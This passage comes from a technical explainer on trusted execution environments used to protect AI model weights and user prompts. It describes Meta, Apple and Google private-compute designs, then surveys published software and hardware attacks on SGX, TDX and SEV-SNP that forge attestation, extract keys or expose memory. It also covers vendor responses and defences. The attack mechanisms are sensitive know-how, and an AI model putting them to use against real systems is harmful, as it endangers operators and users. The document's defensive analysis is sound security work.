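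2. It sends an encrypted connection request through a relay run by Fastly, another outside company. Fastly can see the phone's IP address but not the request.
3. Meta's gateway receives the request without the IP address, checks the credential and picks a server.
4. The server returns its evidence, the log operator's signatures and the current revocation list.
5. The phone compares them with rules built into the app, such as the minimum firmware versions and the keys of AMD and Cloudflare.
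6. If every check passes, the phone sends the messages.

Because the gateway picks a server without knowing who is asking, an attacker targeting a specific user would have to compromise a large part of the system. For some features, later messages go straight to the chosen server and may reveal the user's IP address to Meta. In those cases, Meta relies on random selection among a minimum number of servers and strict limits on retries.

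Meta's stated principle is that tampering should either stop data from reaching the server, which is known as failing closed, or become publicly discoverable. A virtual machine shuts down during start-up if its GPU firmware does not match NVIDIA's published values, and a phone sends nothing if it receives an expired revocation list. The service therefore depends on its outside partners. If Cloudflare stopped signing revocation lists, the service would presumably stop within a day.

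The second half, public discovery, is less complete. Meta releases the programs only to "eligible researchers" and sometimes delays release, typically by up to 90 days, when the programs contain security fixes that are still confidential. It keeps the models and the system prompts (standing instructions a model receives before the user's text) private. Outsiders can see from the log that a system prompt has changed, but they can't read the new instructions, including any about how to handle people's messages.

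Some data also leave the TEE by design. If a user's question needs current information, the model writes a search query and sends it unencrypted to Meta's ordinary servers, which forward it to a search company. Meta limits queries to 100 characters and to five per prompt, and users can see the queries and turn the feature off. Attestation checks would still pass, because the approved program is doing what its developers intended.

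Meta writes the app that runs the phone's checks. Users can export a report containing the evidence and the log operator's signature for someone else to verify, but the same app produces that report. A determined sceptic would have to examine the app as well as the server.

### Apple and Google

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* follows the same pattern for requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. The device encrypts the key to its request only for servers whose measurements match a release in a public log. Apple also gives researchers tools to run a nearly unmodified copy of the server software on a Mac.

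Apple has extended the service to Google's data centres, where it uses Intel TDX and NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. According to Google Cloud, the two companies jointly developed and open-sourced the host software. The servers also contain Google's Titan chip, which Google Cloud describes as the basis for checking that they start correctly. This spreads trust across more companies, since Apple supplies the service, Google runs the machines, and Intel and NVIDIA vouch for the processors.

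Google's *Private AI Compute* offers a similar service for its Gemini models, which run on TPUs, AI chips that Google designs. Google describes the protection on those chips as "comparable to a typical TEE", which is a looser claim than calling it a TEE. Google reports that only attested programs run on the trusted servers, that administrators have no access to them, and that the servers attest each other before they exchange data. The security firm NCC Group (2025) reviewed parts of the system, including the log checks, the relay that hides users' IP addresses and the controls on administrators.

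Google designs these chips, runs the servers and writes the software. Meta also runs its own servers, but AMD and NVIDIA sign the evidence about them, so Meta could not forge that evidence without extracting a key or getting help from a chip maker. Google's service has no such separation, so users who distrust Google have to rely on the log and on outside reviewers.

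## Attacks by software on the host

A key service that releases the weights to an approved program then relies on the processor to keep the host out. Since 2018, researchers have broken that isolation many times using only software on the host. In most of these attacks, the attacker controls the hypervisor, as a dishonest administrator of the rented server would. The mildest attacks reveal a little about what the program is doing. The worst let the attacker read and change all of a virtual machine's memory, and obtain signed evidence for a program that isn't running.

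### Leaks through shared hardware

A TEE shares caches, memory and a power supply with the rest of the machine, and the hypervisor still manages much of this hardware. On SEV-SNP, for instance, the hypervisor can mark a page of memory as absent, so that the virtual machine's next access to it causes a fault. The fault reveals which page the program used, but not its contents.

Memory addresses alone can reveal a prompt. Suppose a model runs on the main processor and looks up each token in a table that holds 4,096 two-byte numbers per token. Each row takes up 8,192 bytes, or exactly two pages. If the rows line up with page boundaries, the order in which the program uses those pages reveals the prompt token by token. Doing this lookup on a GPU avoids this particular leak.

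*Lost in the Pages* (2025) describes an attack that uses SEV-SNP's page faults to recover a customer's secret program, written in the portable WebAssembly format. Cache attacks can locate memory accesses more precisely than page faults can. One cache attack on SEV-SNP distinguished accesses 256 bytes apart and recovered 4,096 bits of an RSA private key from a single run, with 99.7% of the bits correct.

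Other attacks use the processor's own monitoring tools. According to SecurityWeek, CounterSEVeillance reads the counters that record events such as cache misses. It combines these counts with single-stepping, in which the hypervisor interrupts the virtual machine after every instruction. PowerHooK uses the processor's power readings. According to AMD, it makes the processor repeat parts of the victim's code until faint differences in power use reveal bytes of an encryption key.

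### Constant-time code and its limits

The standard defence is constant-time code, in which no branch, memory address or instruction of variable duration depends on a secret. For example, a program might have to choose between two values, a and b, according to a secret bit. Ordinary code tests the bit and jumps to one of two places, which an observer can tell apart. Constant-time code computes this instead:

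result = b ⊕ (m ∧ (a ⊕ b))

Here ⊕ is XOR, ∧ is bitwise AND, and m is all ones to choose a or all zeros to choose b. The processor executes the same instructions and uses the same addresses in both cases.

Constant-time code is practical in cryptographic libraries because keys are small. A constant-time token lookup would have to read the whole table and keep one row. With 32,000 tokens, it would read about 262 MB for each token of the prompt, instead of 8 KB. Rewriting an entire serving program as constant-time code would be slow and laborious, and a compiler can reintroduce branches that the programmer removed.

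Constant-time code only prevents leaks through timing and memory addresses, so it doesn't stop attacks that read a secret directly from the processor or corrupt a calculation.

### Why vendors exclude some side channels

Chip makers don't promise to stop every leak of this kind. Researchers showed that a hypervisor could spy through features that divide up cache space and memory bandwidth. AMD replied in *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* that all the techniques were outside SEV-SNP's threat model. Intel has long told SGX developers to protect their own code against side channels.

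Vendors have good reasons to treat side channels as out of scope. Cloud computing is cheap because customers share hardware, and closing every channel would mean reserving caches and memory bandwidth for each customer. The processor also cannot distinguish a program's secret data from the rest. But the exclusion leaves a verifier with little to check, because a vendor may never patch a leak it considers out of scope.

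Settings can close some of these channels. AMD's firmware specification lets a customer set a virtual machine's policy to require that the host turn off the power readings PowerHooK uses. The attestation report includes this policy, so a verifier can reject any virtual machine whose policy lacks this requirement.

### When the processor leaks the data itself

Modern processors save time by executing instructions before confirming that the program is allowed to run them. If it isn't, they discard the results, but traces can remain in the caches. In 2018, Foreshadow used such traces to read data from SGX enclaves, including the key that Intel's quoting enclave uses to sign quotes.

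In 2020 SGAxe extracted attestation keys again, from a machine with all the patches then available. In 2023 Downfall read data that certain instructions had left in a buffer inside the processor. Intel answered each attack with new microcode and a higher patch level, so verifiers could tell which machines had the fix.

Researchers at ETH Zurich and Google disclosed Skyfall, a similar attack on AMD processors, in November 2026. The processor uses a short hash of the address to find data in its cache quickly. *SKYFALL* explains that two addresses can have the same hash, so an attacker can choose an address that leads the processor to somebody else's data. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes how the team made a virtual machine fail to start after the processor had cached part of the machine's saved state. The processor skipped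 the usual clean-up.

The team recovered register values and a disk-encryption key. They had altered the test machine's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers, and they expect a real attacker would single-step the machine to reach that moment. The attack depends on gaps in AMD's fixes for an earlier group of flaws, disclosed in July 2025. As with SGAxe, a machine fully patched at the time was still vulnerable to the next version of the attack.

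### Faults and interrupts

An attacker who can't read a secret may still be able to make the program miscalculate. RSA signatures show why that matters. The public key includes N, the product of two secret primes p and q, and an exponent e. To save time, many programs compute the signature s of a message m in two halves, one using p and one using q. If a fault spoils only the q half, sᵉ − m is still divisible by p but no longer by q, so anyone can find p:

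p = greatest common divisor of (sᵉ − m) and N

With p = 5, q = 11, e = 3 and m = 2, the correct signature is 18. If a fault changes it to 8, then 8³ − 2 = 510, and the greatest common divisor of 510 and 55 is 5.

In 2019, Plundervolt caused faults in SGX enclaves by lowering the processor's voltage through a software interface. Intel's fix locks the interface. CacheWarp attacks SEV-SNP by discarding a virtual machine's latest writes before they reach memory, so the machine continues with old values. Researchers used this to log in without a password and then gain administrator rights.

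*StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that exploits simultaneous multithreading, in which one processor core runs two threads at once. According to AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*, a hypervisor on one thread can change the core's configuration and corrupt the stack pointer of a virtual machine on the other. The stack pointer marks where a program keeps its working data and the addresses it returns to after each function. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack can recover an RSA key from a single faulty signature, bypass password checks and run code in the virtual machine's kernel.

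AMD rates the severity of StackWarp at 3.2 out of 10 on one version of the standard scale and 4.6 on a newer one. AMD counts a limited loss of integrity and no loss of confidentiality, which seems far too mild for an attack that ends in control of the kernel. AMD has issued new microcode. A model owner can also forbid multithreading in the launch policy, which reduces speed somewhat, and Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde confirm in *BREAKFAST* that the attestation report reflects this setting.

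In Heckler, a 2024 attack, the hypervisor sends false interrupts to a virtual machine. SecurityWeek's *Confidential VMs Hacked via New Ahoi Attacks* reports that these can alter the data and control flow of programs on both SEV-SNP and TDX. The fix was made in the Linux kernel that runs inside the virtual machine. The firmware version doesn't show whether a machine has the fix, so a verifier has to check the kernel's measurement.

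TDXdown, also from 2024, defeated Intel's protection against single-stepping. The TDX module checked for suspiciously short intervals between interrupts, and the attackers slowed the processor down so that the intervals seemed normal. Intel fixed this in a new version of the module.

### Ciphertext that the host can read

When SEV-SNP encrypts a guest's memory, the same plaintext at the same physical address produces the same ciphertext, which the hypervisor can normally read. An attacker who could encrypt a guess at the secret's address could therefore check it by comparing the two ciphertexts.

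*Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) describes an attack that recovers secrets from memory encrypted by SEV-SNP. The hypervisor can ask the security processor to move a page, which re-encrypts the data for the new address. A 16-byte block has 2¹²⁸ possible values, far too many to guess, but an attacker who already knows fifteen of the bytes needs at most 256 guesses to find the last one. The attack exploits the way programs use memory to narrow the guesses to single bytes, and it recovered encryption keys and passwords.

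Constant-time code does not protect against this. If the formula above writes its result over b, the ciphertext changes when the program selects a and stays the same when it selects b. Large AI models are also targets. Schlüter and colleagues list earlier attacks that use visible ciphertext, including Hypertheft and Ciphersteal, which extract a neural network's weights and its users' inputs.

AMD's newer processors offer ciphertext hiding, a feature that returns a fixed value instead of the ciphertext when the hypervisor reads private memory. The customer can require it in the launch policy, and can also forbid the hypervisor from moving pages. The Hacker News (2025) reports that AMD released mitigations for Heracles and for a related attack, Relocate-Vote. A model owner with a choice of servers should probably insist on ciphertext hiding, because it blocks the whole group of attacks that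 rely on reading ciphertext. It does not protect against an attacker who can get the security processor to decrypt the memory.

### Fabricked: firmware that nobody trusts sets the routes

The most damaging recent attacks on SEV-SNP target the connections inside the processor. An AMD server processor consists of several smaller chips joined by a network called the Infinity Fabric, which carries requests between the main cores, the security processor, the memory and attached devices. The ETH Zurich researchers explain on XCA, a website about what they call interconnect corruption attacks, that AMD designed this network for speed and flexibility, on machines whose owners trusted the start-up firmware and the hypervisor. SEV-SNP is meant to work without trusting either, yet both can change how the network behaves.

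The fabric keeps separate routing rules for memory and devices. The security processor sets the memory rules and locks them before the main cores start. The UEFI start-up firmware sets the device rules, because the motherboard's maker knows which devices are attached. UEFI should then send the security processor a request to lock those rules as well. Schlüter and colleagues installed modified UEFI that never sent this request, and SEV-SNP still started.

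Unlocked device rules can be harmful even though SEV-SNP keeps nothing important on devices, because an address can fall under both the device rules and the memory rules. The researchers found that the fabric resolved this conflict differently depending on where the request came from. It sent the main cores' memory requests to memory, but for the security processor's requests it checked the device rules first, even when the request was meant for memory.

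Suppose address 5000 is in memory, and the attacker adds a device rule that maps it to a nonexistent device. A main core's writes to 5000 still reach memory, but the fabric discards the security processor's writes and reports no error.

The attacker switches this rule on while the security processor is filling in the reverse map table, which records who owns each page of memory. SEV-SNP then starts normally, but the table still contains whatever the hypervisor put there beforehand. Without the entries that are supposed to stop it from writing to the table, the hypervisor can remove the write protection from any page.

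Schlüter and colleagues used this ability to attack the page where the security processor keeps a virtual machine's measurement and policy, including its debug setting. The security processor encrypts the page, but only the reverse map table prevents changes to it.

To switch on debug mode, the attacker overwrites the encrypted block that contains the debug setting. The block then decrypts to random data, so the setting has a 50% chance of coming out as "on". If it doesn't, the attacker tries again, and the virtual machine can't detect the failed attempts. The attack should take two tries on average, and in 1,006 trials it took an average of 1.97, which lasted 1.59 milliseconds. Once debug mode is on, the security processor will decrypt or alter any of the virtual machine's memory at the attacker's request, even though the machine passed attestation with debug mode off. A new attestation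 report might not reveal the change, since the attacker could presumably restore the old block first.

To forge a report, the attacker starts the approved program, copies its encrypted measurement, and puts the copy in place of an altered program's measurement. This doesn't depend on chance, and it worked every time. In the example of the rented server, the administrator could delete the filter and still receive a report with the hash c3a7. The chip's key signs the report, which contains the verifier's nonce and the correct value for the network connection. Of the checks described so far, only the one on the firmware version would detect the forgery.

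The researchers reported the flaw to AMD on August 3, 2025. AMD sent fixes to server makers between November 26 and December 15, and published *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) on April 14. There, AMD attributes the flaw, CVE-2025-54510, to security processor firmware that failed to check whether the routing rules were locked. Schlüter and colleagues also want the fabric to route the security processor's memory requests by the memory rules, as it does for the main cores. They can't tell whether that would require new chips.

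AMD's description mentions only some Zen 5 products, the only generation the researchers could test, but the advisory lists fixes for two earlier generations too. Its severity score of 5.9 reflects a loss of integrity but not of confidentiality, although the researchers could read all of a virtual machine's memory. The advisory also gives the lowest firmware version that a verifier should accept for each processor generation.

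### BreakFAST, Staleus and Mior

Before Fabricked, RMPocalypse also attacked the reverse map table during start-up. With a single write to the table, Schlüter and Shinde broke SEV-SNP on all three generations of supported processors. According to AMD, as relayed by the server maker MiTAC Computing, the hypervisor could interfere while the security processor was still setting up the table. AMD has since released a fix. Three further attacks from 2026 again targeted the Infinity Fabric.

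BreakFAST uses the security processor as a "confused deputy", a privileged component that an attacker can direct through ordinary requests. The fabric ranks requests by privilege and blocks certain changes requested by the hypervisor. Giersfeld and colleagues found that the hypervisor could make the address of an internal component overlap with ordinary memory. When the hypervisor then requested a routine operation on that memory, the security processor's write, which had the highest privilege on the chip, reached the internal component. The researchers used this to switch off the check that keeps devices out of protected memory. They forged reports and enabled debug mode on two generations of processors, in 1 to 25 milliseconds.

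XCA's *Staleus* describes an attack that makes the security processor read outdated data, without changing any routes. When one part of a processor reads memory, the hardware normally checks whether a cache holds a newer copy. The hypervisor could switch off that check for the security processor, which let the researchers forge the page that holds a virtual machine's measurement and policy. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* stresses that the attack depends on precise timing and rates it at 4.0. The researchers report that it worked every time on both chips they tested, so the timing requirement doesn't seem to offer much protection.

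The Mior attack, made public in November 2026, requires control of the hypervisor and UEFI as well as a plug-in device. According to XCA's *Mior* (2026), the attacker redirects the security processor's reads and writes from memory to that device. The Hacker News reports that the team chose a graphics card because it thinks the security processor reads back what it has written, and a card can return the expected values. Start-up then finishes without errors even though part of the reverse map table is still empty. The attack gave access to memory in all 1,000 attempts, and it also forged reports. Ciphertext hiding made no difference. The team tested a single Zen 5 processor and considers the two previous generations potentially affected.

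| Attack | Control needed | What it breaks | Forged evidence? | Repair | What a verifier can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow, SGAxe (SGX) | Operating system | Confidentiality | Yes | Microcode | Patch level |
| Downfall (SGX) | A program on the same core | Confidentiality | In principle | Microcode | Patch level |
| Plundervolt (SGX) | Operating system | Integrity, then keys | No | Microcode and BIOS setting | Patch level |
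| TDXdown (TDX) | Hypervisor | Confidentiality | No | TDX module | Module version |
| Heckler (SEV-SNP, TDX) | Hypervisor | Both | No | Customer's kernel | Kernel measurement |
| CacheWarp (SEV-SNP) | Hypervisor | Both | No | Microcode | Microcode version |
| StackWarp (SEV-SNP) | Hypervisor, with multithreading on | Both | No | Microcode | Microcode version, multithreading setting |
| Heracles (SEV-SNP) | Hypervisor | Confidentiality | No | New policy options | Policy in the report |
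| Skyfall (SEV-SNP) | Hypervisor | Confidentiality | No | Microcode and platform firmware | Probably the microcode version |
| Fabricked (SEV-SNP) | Hypervisor and UEFI | Both | Yes | Security processor's firmware | Minimum version published by AMD |
| BreakFAST (SEV-SNP) | Hypervisor | Both | Yes | Platform firmware | Nothing since September 2026 |
| Staleus (SEV-SNP) | Hypervisor | Both | Yes | Platform firmware | No value published |
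| Mior (SEV-SNP) | Hypervisor, UEFI and a device | Both | Yes | Security processor's and platform firmware | Probably the firmware version |

Most of the recent entries in the table concern AMD, but that doesn't show that Intel's TDX is safer. Outsiders can study AMD's start-up checks more easily than Intel's, and the flaw that Google's reviewers found in TDX was also severe.

### A patch protects only those who demand it

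The vendors have fixed most of these flaws, but a dishonest host can keep running the old firmware. Each fix therefore helps the model owner only once the key service's policy requires it. For fifth-generation EPYC processors, the Fabricked fix raises the firmware's security version to 5. If the policy still accepts version 4, the key service will release the weights to a machine that can forge its measurement.

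Customers also learn about flaws late. AMD's first Fabricked fix reached server makers 139 days before the public advisory, and during that time customers had no published reason to raise the minimum version. Schlüter and colleagues describe this arrangement as awkward because cloud providers must hear of a flaw before their customers in order to install the patch, even though the providers may be the attackers.

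Even a careful customer may not know what to check for in the attestation report. AMD has identified repairs by version numbers, by "mitigation bits" in the report and, in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, by a "platform info bit". AMD (2026) deleted the values for BreakFAST from its advisory on September 24, and the revision note doesn't explain why. The BreakFAST and Staleus fixes came in the same firmware packages as the Fabricked fix, so a server with the complete package should have all three. But the report lists the versions of individual components, not the package, and AMD doesn't say that the version required for Fabricked also proves the other repairs are present.

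The key extraction by Shen and Qin makes the version check unreliable on third-generation EPYC processors. AMD's certificates identify the processor's generation, so a key service can refuse third-generation processors, which seems the sensible choice when the weights are valuable.

To fix Mior, AMD lists new firmware for the security processor dated August 12, 2026, but it planned to send server makers the platform firmware only in December. A model owner who wants to launch in early December may not find a server with the complete fix. They can wait, or they can release the key knowing that the attack is public and that they can't take the weights back.

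## Attacks that need physical access to the server

Someone who can open the server's case can get around many of the processor's access checks. The prompts, the decryption key and many of the processor's own records pass through memory modules outside the chip, and an interposer on the wires can observe or change that traffic. The processor encrypts the data with AES-XTS, which gives repeated data the same ciphertext. The encryption also lacks the replay protection of the first SGX chips. Firmware updates can't change how the hardware encrypts memory. A hobbyist can now afford the equipment for these attacks.

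### From $170,000 to $159

*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) presented Membuster, an attack on the original SGX. The attack records which memory addresses the processor uses, since these leave the chip unencrypted even though the data are encrypted. It recovered most of the sensitive data from a single run of a spell checker or a data cache.

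Lee and colleagues also surveyed the available recording equipment and found one analyser for sale at $170,000 and two others for rent at $6,500 and $8,000 a month. Later work cited $170,000 as the cost of such an attack, although renting an analyser for a month cost far less. Projects that relied on TEEs often argued that attackers would need a laboratory and expensive equipment.

The 2024 BadRAM attack needed no interposer. Memory modules carry a small chip containing a kind of digital data sheet, as heise online's *BadRAM* describes it. Shen and Qin explain that BadRAM makes a module report twice its real capacity, so two addresses lead to the same memory location. An attacker can then reach protected data through the second address. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes.

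Battering RAM bypassed those fixes in 2025 by creating the duplicate addresses after the start-up checks had finished. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed it with the University of Birmingham, says the interposer costs under 50 euros. According to the instrument maker Keysight (2025), the attack could read and write SGX enclave memory and falsify attestation on SEV-SNP. WireTap, published around the same time, only observes memory traffic. The Hacker News (2025) quotes WireTap's developers as saying they extracted SGX attestation keys, which would let anyone pose as genuine SGX hardware.

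Both of those interposers worked on DDR4, an older type of server memory. Current servers use DDR5. TEE.fail extended passive observation to DDR5 in October 2025, and DDRop extended active tampering to it in September 2026.

| Attack | Year | Reported cost | Observes or alters? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membuster | 2020 | $170,000 to buy one analyser, or from $6,500 a month to rent | Observes addresses | Data from two SGX programs |
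| BadRAM | 2024 | An altered memory module, no interposer | Alters | Access to protected memory |
| Battering RAM | 2025 | Under $50 | Alters | SGX memory read and changed, SEV-SNP attestation falsified |
| WireTap | 2025 | About $1,000 | Observes data | SGX attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | 2025 | Under $1,000 | Observes data | Intel provisioning keys, forged SGX and TDX quotes |
| DDRop | 2026 | $159 in parts | Alters | TDX measurement forged, victim's memory exposed |

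DDRop costs more than Battering RAM, but the more important change is that a cheap active attack now works on current servers. The $159 is the cost of parts per device when building ten, excluding research and assembly. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the team planned to publish its designs, which would save later attackers much of the research.

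### How repeated ciphertext gives away a key

TEE.fail exploits the repeated ciphertext that deterministic encryption produces. An observer can't decrypt a value but can recognise it when it appears again. This can be enough to recover the private key of a program that signs messages.

ECDSA, the method Intel uses for its quotes, needs a new secret number k for every signature. The signature consists of two public numbers, r and s. With h as the hash of the message and d as the private key, they satisfy this equation, in which all arithmetic uses remainders after division by a public number n:

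d = (s × k − h) / r

Anyone who learns k for one signature can therefore calculate the private key. In a toy case with n = 11, r = 5, s = 2, h = 4 and k = 3, the equation gives d = 2/5 modulo 11. This is 7, because 7 × 5 = 35, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 11.

The signing program handles k in small pieces, using one value from a short table for each. An observer who recognises the encrypted value learns that piece of k. Constant-time code doesn't prevent this. *Poster*, a summary of the TEE.fail work by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, reports that one signing operation was enough to extract an attestation key.

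They also extracted a provisioning certification key, which certifies a machine's attestation keys, from a server that was fully up to date according to Intel's checks. They used it to certify their own attestation keys and sign arbitrary SGX or TDX evidence on a computer with no TEE.

Chuang and colleagues then tested services in use. BuilderNet, which assembles blocks for the Ethereum blockchain, handles millions of dollars a month inside TDX. A dishonest operator could have taken its configuration secrets and traded ahead of its users without detection. On Secret Network, another blockchain, the researchers took a node's private key from memory without attacking Intel's signing enclaves. That key gave them the master key that all the nodes share, so protecting only the attestation keys would not have prevented this attack.

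The result on GPUs matters more to the model owner. The researchers presented evidence from an NVIDIA GPU in another computer as if it came from their own machine, and passed NVIDIA's attestation while running a language-model front end outside any TEE. The GPU's evidence was genuine, and they didn't need to break the GPU to get it. The verifier relied on the processor's quote to show that the GPU belonged to the same protected machine, and the researchers could forge that quote. A key service that requires evidence from both chips could therefore receive two valid signatures and still send the key to an unprotected computer.

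The researchers also succeeded on a Zen 5 server with AMD's ciphertext hiding, where they extracted signing keys from a constant-time program inside a confidential virtual machine.

### How old data pass as current

DDRop exploits the lack of freshness protection for memory. The interposer drops selected writes, so the memory keeps its previous contents and the processor later reads them as current.

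*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) uses the same weakness to take over TDX's page tables. The TDX module fills each new table with empty entries before using it. If those entries never reach memory, the table keeps whatever an attacker left there beforehand. The paper reports that this worked every time and let an attacker's own virtual machine reach any physical address on the server.

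They used this access to corrupt the encrypted record that contains a victim virtual machine's debug setting. Each attempt had a 50% chance of switching debug mode on. The hypervisor could then copy the victim's memory in readable form and restore the original record. The victim kept running, and its attestation status did not change.

In a second attack, the researchers started a virtual machine and replaced its launch measurement with that of a legitimate program. The TDX module then issued a valid report containing the false value. An administrator of the rented server could use this attack to start a version without the filter and obtain a quote with the approved hash, c3a7. The verifier couldn't rely on the runtime registers either, because they depend on the firmware that the launch measurement is supposed to identify.

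Both attacks work in TDX's default mode, which Intel calls logical integrity. The optional cryptographic integrity mode blocks tampering between virtual machines with different encryption keys, but in the forgery the attacker alters their own virtual machine under that machine's key.

| Attack | Stopped by logical integrity? | Stopped by cryptographic integrity? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising repeated values, as in TEE.fail | No | Probably not, since the encryption still repeats |
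| Duplicate addresses, as in Battering RAM | No | Intel says it provides additional protection |
| Exposing a victim's memory through debug mode, as in DDRop | No | Yes |
| Forging the measurement of the attacker's own virtual machine, as in DDRop | No | No |

A model owner should still prefer a server with cryptographic integrity switched on, because it protects a virtual machine that is already running with the weights in memory. Cryptographic integrity doesn't protect the decision to release the key, since the forged measurement works whether it is on or off.

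### Are physical attacks in scope?

Intel and AMD both treat these attacks as outside what their products protect against. After WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel said that its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality against physical attackers and no protection against replay, as its engineers had stated in 2021. It declined to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. In the same notice, Intel thanked the security company Fortanix for describing a possible replay attack using an interposer, so Intel knew of the idea about a year before DDRop. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) adds the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 to the list of affected processors, but does not change the company's position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for a mitigation.

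Chuang and colleagues reply that the vendors rely on the data centre's operator for physical security, while many applications use TEEs precisely to avoid trusting the operator. De Meulemeester and colleagues note that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) similarly describes the technology's appeal as separating whoever runs the chip from whoever secures it.

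The vendors documented that physical attacks are out of scope, but a customer who reads that a product keeps out the cloud provider is unlikely to guess that this means only the provider's software, not its physical access to the server. The exclusion also affects verification, because there may be no new patch level for a verifier to require after an out-of-scope flaw is found, and every affected machine can keep reporting that it is up to date.

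De Meulemeester and colleagues say that an attacker needs physical access only once, briefly, to install the interposer, and can then work entirely in software. They list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and access compelled by the authorities as possible routes.

### Lists of known chips

Since the encryption can't be patched, Intel advises relying parties to find out how well a platform is physically protected. They could keep a list of known machines, as Birkholz and colleagues suggest, and include only those in guarded buildings. SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP all provide the unique processor identifier that such a list needs.

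The list works even against quotes forged with a key from an attacker's own server, because Intel's certificate ties that key to the chip it came from.

Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, proposes that the organisation guarding a machine sign a certificate for the machine's chip identifier, which any verifier can check after the ordinary attestation. The extra check added about 5 milliseconds in tests. The organisation can revoke a certificate without waiting for the chip maker. It needs to do so promptly when it sells a server, because verifiers will otherwise still trust the machine once the buyer has it.

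Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. AMD's signing keys for cloud companies also identify which company a report came from, though Sakurai doubts that AMD would offer them to other kinds of organisation.

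All these schemes depend on the organisation that guards the machine. Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own servers, and the paper states that its guarantee rests on trust in the organisation's physical security. If a technician puts an interposer into a listed machine, the machine's identifier is still correct and the certificate is still valid.

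An attacker could also extract a machine's keys before it joins the list, during delivery, and use them years later. Sakurai suggests resetting the platform when it is installed, so that keys from an earlier owner or handler no longer work.

### Proof that a machine is in a data centre

*Proof of Cloud* links the processor's evidence to evidence from a TPM that the cloud company has certified. The design, called Data Center Execution Assurance, works roughly like this on Intel TDX:

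1. The verifier asks the virtual machine for a TDX quote and a TPM quote.
2. The processor's quote reports the firmware, kernel and applications that started. The TPM's quote reports overlapping measurements under a key that the cloud company vouches for.
3. The verifier, or a program inside the virtual machine, checks that the two sets of measurements agree.

The comparison is meant to catch a proxy attack, in which someone runs the virtual machine on a computer at home but forwards the TPM requests to an uncompromised machine in a data centre. If customers install their own hypervisor, the design also links the virtual machine to the TPM by putting a hash of the TPM's signing key into the virtual machine's TDX quote. The TPM makes that key available only if the expected host software has started. The prototype doesn't support SEV-SNP, which lacks TDX's runtime registers.

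The security argument assumes that nobody can forge the processor's signature, but TEE.fail undermines that assumption. An attacker with a key from a machine elsewhere could perhaps forge a TDX quote that matches the TPM of a rented cloud server. Checking the chip identifier as well should prevent this, so the two remedies work better together.

The design explicitly includes the data centre in the trusted computing base, treating it as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party". The rationale is that a provider would lose more in reputation and revenue by tampering with its own servers than it could gain. The design therefore does not satisfy a customer who wants to avoid trusting the provider at all.

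The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a separate project, tries to spread this trust across several independent organisations. Sakurai describes a public registry, run jointly by these organisations, that links chips to physical locations. Members can check a machine's location in person, and a majority must approve each addition. This would make it harder for a single dishonest operator to list a machine in a garage as one in a data centre. But a visit shows only where the machine was that day, and someone still has to prevent technicians from tampering with it afterwards.

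### Seals and new encryption

Installing DDRop takes only minutes, so a model owner can't rely on noticing that the machine was offline. A seal or a tamper-evident enclosure could show that someone has opened the server. But someone has to inspect the seal, and if the operator does, the model owner has to trust the operator again. An enclosure that erases its keys when opened would avoid this, provided that the attestation evidence covers the enclosure and nobody installed an interposer before it was closed. It would also complicate ordinary maintenance, such as replacing a faulty memory module.

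In November 2026 AMD announced tamper-resistant chips in its Versal line, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. These chips are for embedded systems and are separate from the EPYC processors that run confidential virtual machines.

New memory encryption could fix both root causes, as the original SGX did for a small amount of memory, but it is hard to do this for hundreds of gigabytes without slowing the server too much. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't change the encryption engine through microcode, and Sakurai considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a hardware fix.

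Counters and replay protection don't hide memory addresses. The Membuster attack, which exploits those addresses, worked against the original SGX, which had both protections. Lee and colleagues say that stopping it would require either programs whose memory access patterns don't depend on secrets, which are slow, or memory modules with built-in decryption circuits.

### A large cloud, a small host and a hostile state

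The fall in price matters differently depending on who controls the building.

A large cloud company has guards, access logs and a reputation to lose, so the realistic attacker is one of its technicians. A technician would probably have needed a wealthy backer when the equipment cost $170,000, but doesn't need one now that it costs $159. Lists of known chips help because they exclude every machine outside the company's buildings. But if a list covers the company's whole fleet, a technician can extract a key from the easiest target without touching the server the model owner is renting. A short list of dedicated machines would be safer, though less convenient and probably more expensive.

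With a small host, the owner, administrator and technician may be the same person, and a certificate from that person shows only that the machine is theirs. Attestation still helps against intruders who break in over the network, but it gives little protection against the host, who can open the case at any time and has less reputation to lose. A model owner who would not give such a host the weights under an ordinary contract should probably not release the key based on an attestation quote either.

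The price of equipment never offered much protection against a state, which could have afforded the $170,000 analyser in 2020. KU Leuven mentions large-scale government surveillance as one way an attacker might reach a server. A state can also order a cloud company to open a machine and keep the order secret. Customers may never find out, which makes the argument from reputation much weaker.

If a hostile state owns the building, proof of location can at best give the model owner a reason to withhold the key. Outsiders are in a worse position if they want to check that the state itself is running only an approved program. The state can prepare the machine before anyone connects to it, forge the launch measurement and answer every challenge with a valid signature from a genuine chip. Unless the outsiders have their own inspectors at the machine, they would have to rely almost entirely on the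 state's assurances.

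## Protecting the whole workload on a GPU, and what it costs

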